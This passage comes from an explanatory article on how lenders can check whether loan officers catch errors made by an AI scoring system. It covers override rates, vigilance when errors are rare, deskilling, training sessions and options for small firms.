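Teams A, B and C all have an override rate of 0.5 per cent, but team A has an excellent system and catches every error, team B misses nine errors in ten, and team C would do better to accept every AI decision. The low override rate in Poland's job centres is similarly ambiguous by itself. It is worrying because staff there reportedly lack time and fear their supervisors.

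A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating, since it may mean that the model has changed or that the officers have too many files. Setting a target for the rate would be a mistake, because officers told by the bank to override 3 per cent of decisions could do so by choosing them at random.

### How do staff keep the skill when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 picture in 100 did. An officer who handles 40 files a day sees about two wrong outputs daily if the system's error rate is 5 per cent. If the rate falls to 0.5 per cent, the officer sees about one a week and may no longer expect it.

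That experiment concerned attention, but people may also lose the underlying skill. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth of a type that can become cancerous fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Lending is a different task, but a loan officer who always sees the score first could plausibly get worse at judging an application without it.

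Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses. The bank could hold a short monthly session in which a third of the files contain errors. It should keep these sessions separate from the hidden tests, which measure how officers perform when errors are rare. Officers could also decide a few files each week before seeing the score, which would keep them in practice and show whether their judgement was getting worse.

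### What can a small organisation do?

A lender with three loan officers cannot run a test with 1,000 files. If its officers catch 12 of 20 inserted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. They would have to review 94 correct outputs without a mistaken override to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their false override rate is below 3.2 per cent.

A lender with only three officers can still find misunderstandings. If two of them think that 78 is a rank, the lender needs no statistics to see the problem. Twice a year, it could go through 20 invented files with all three and discuss every wrong answer. A second person could also recheck every override, which would not take long if there were only a few each month.

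Small lenders that use the same system could share test files and combine their results. Twenty lenders with 50 files each would have 1,000 between them. The combined results would show how well the system's users perform on average, but not whether a particular lender's officers are above or below that average. A trade association could organise this and also negotiate with the supplier, which may ignore a request for records from one small customer.

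The FCA expects firms' controls to be proportionate to their size, but a small lender's applicants need correct decisions as much as a large bank's do. If the lender can't check whether its officers catch errors, it can give the system less to decide. It could use a short points table that officers can work through by hand, or let the system approve applications but leave every refusal to a person. If the lender refuses five applications a week, an officer could spend an hour on each and phone the applicant.
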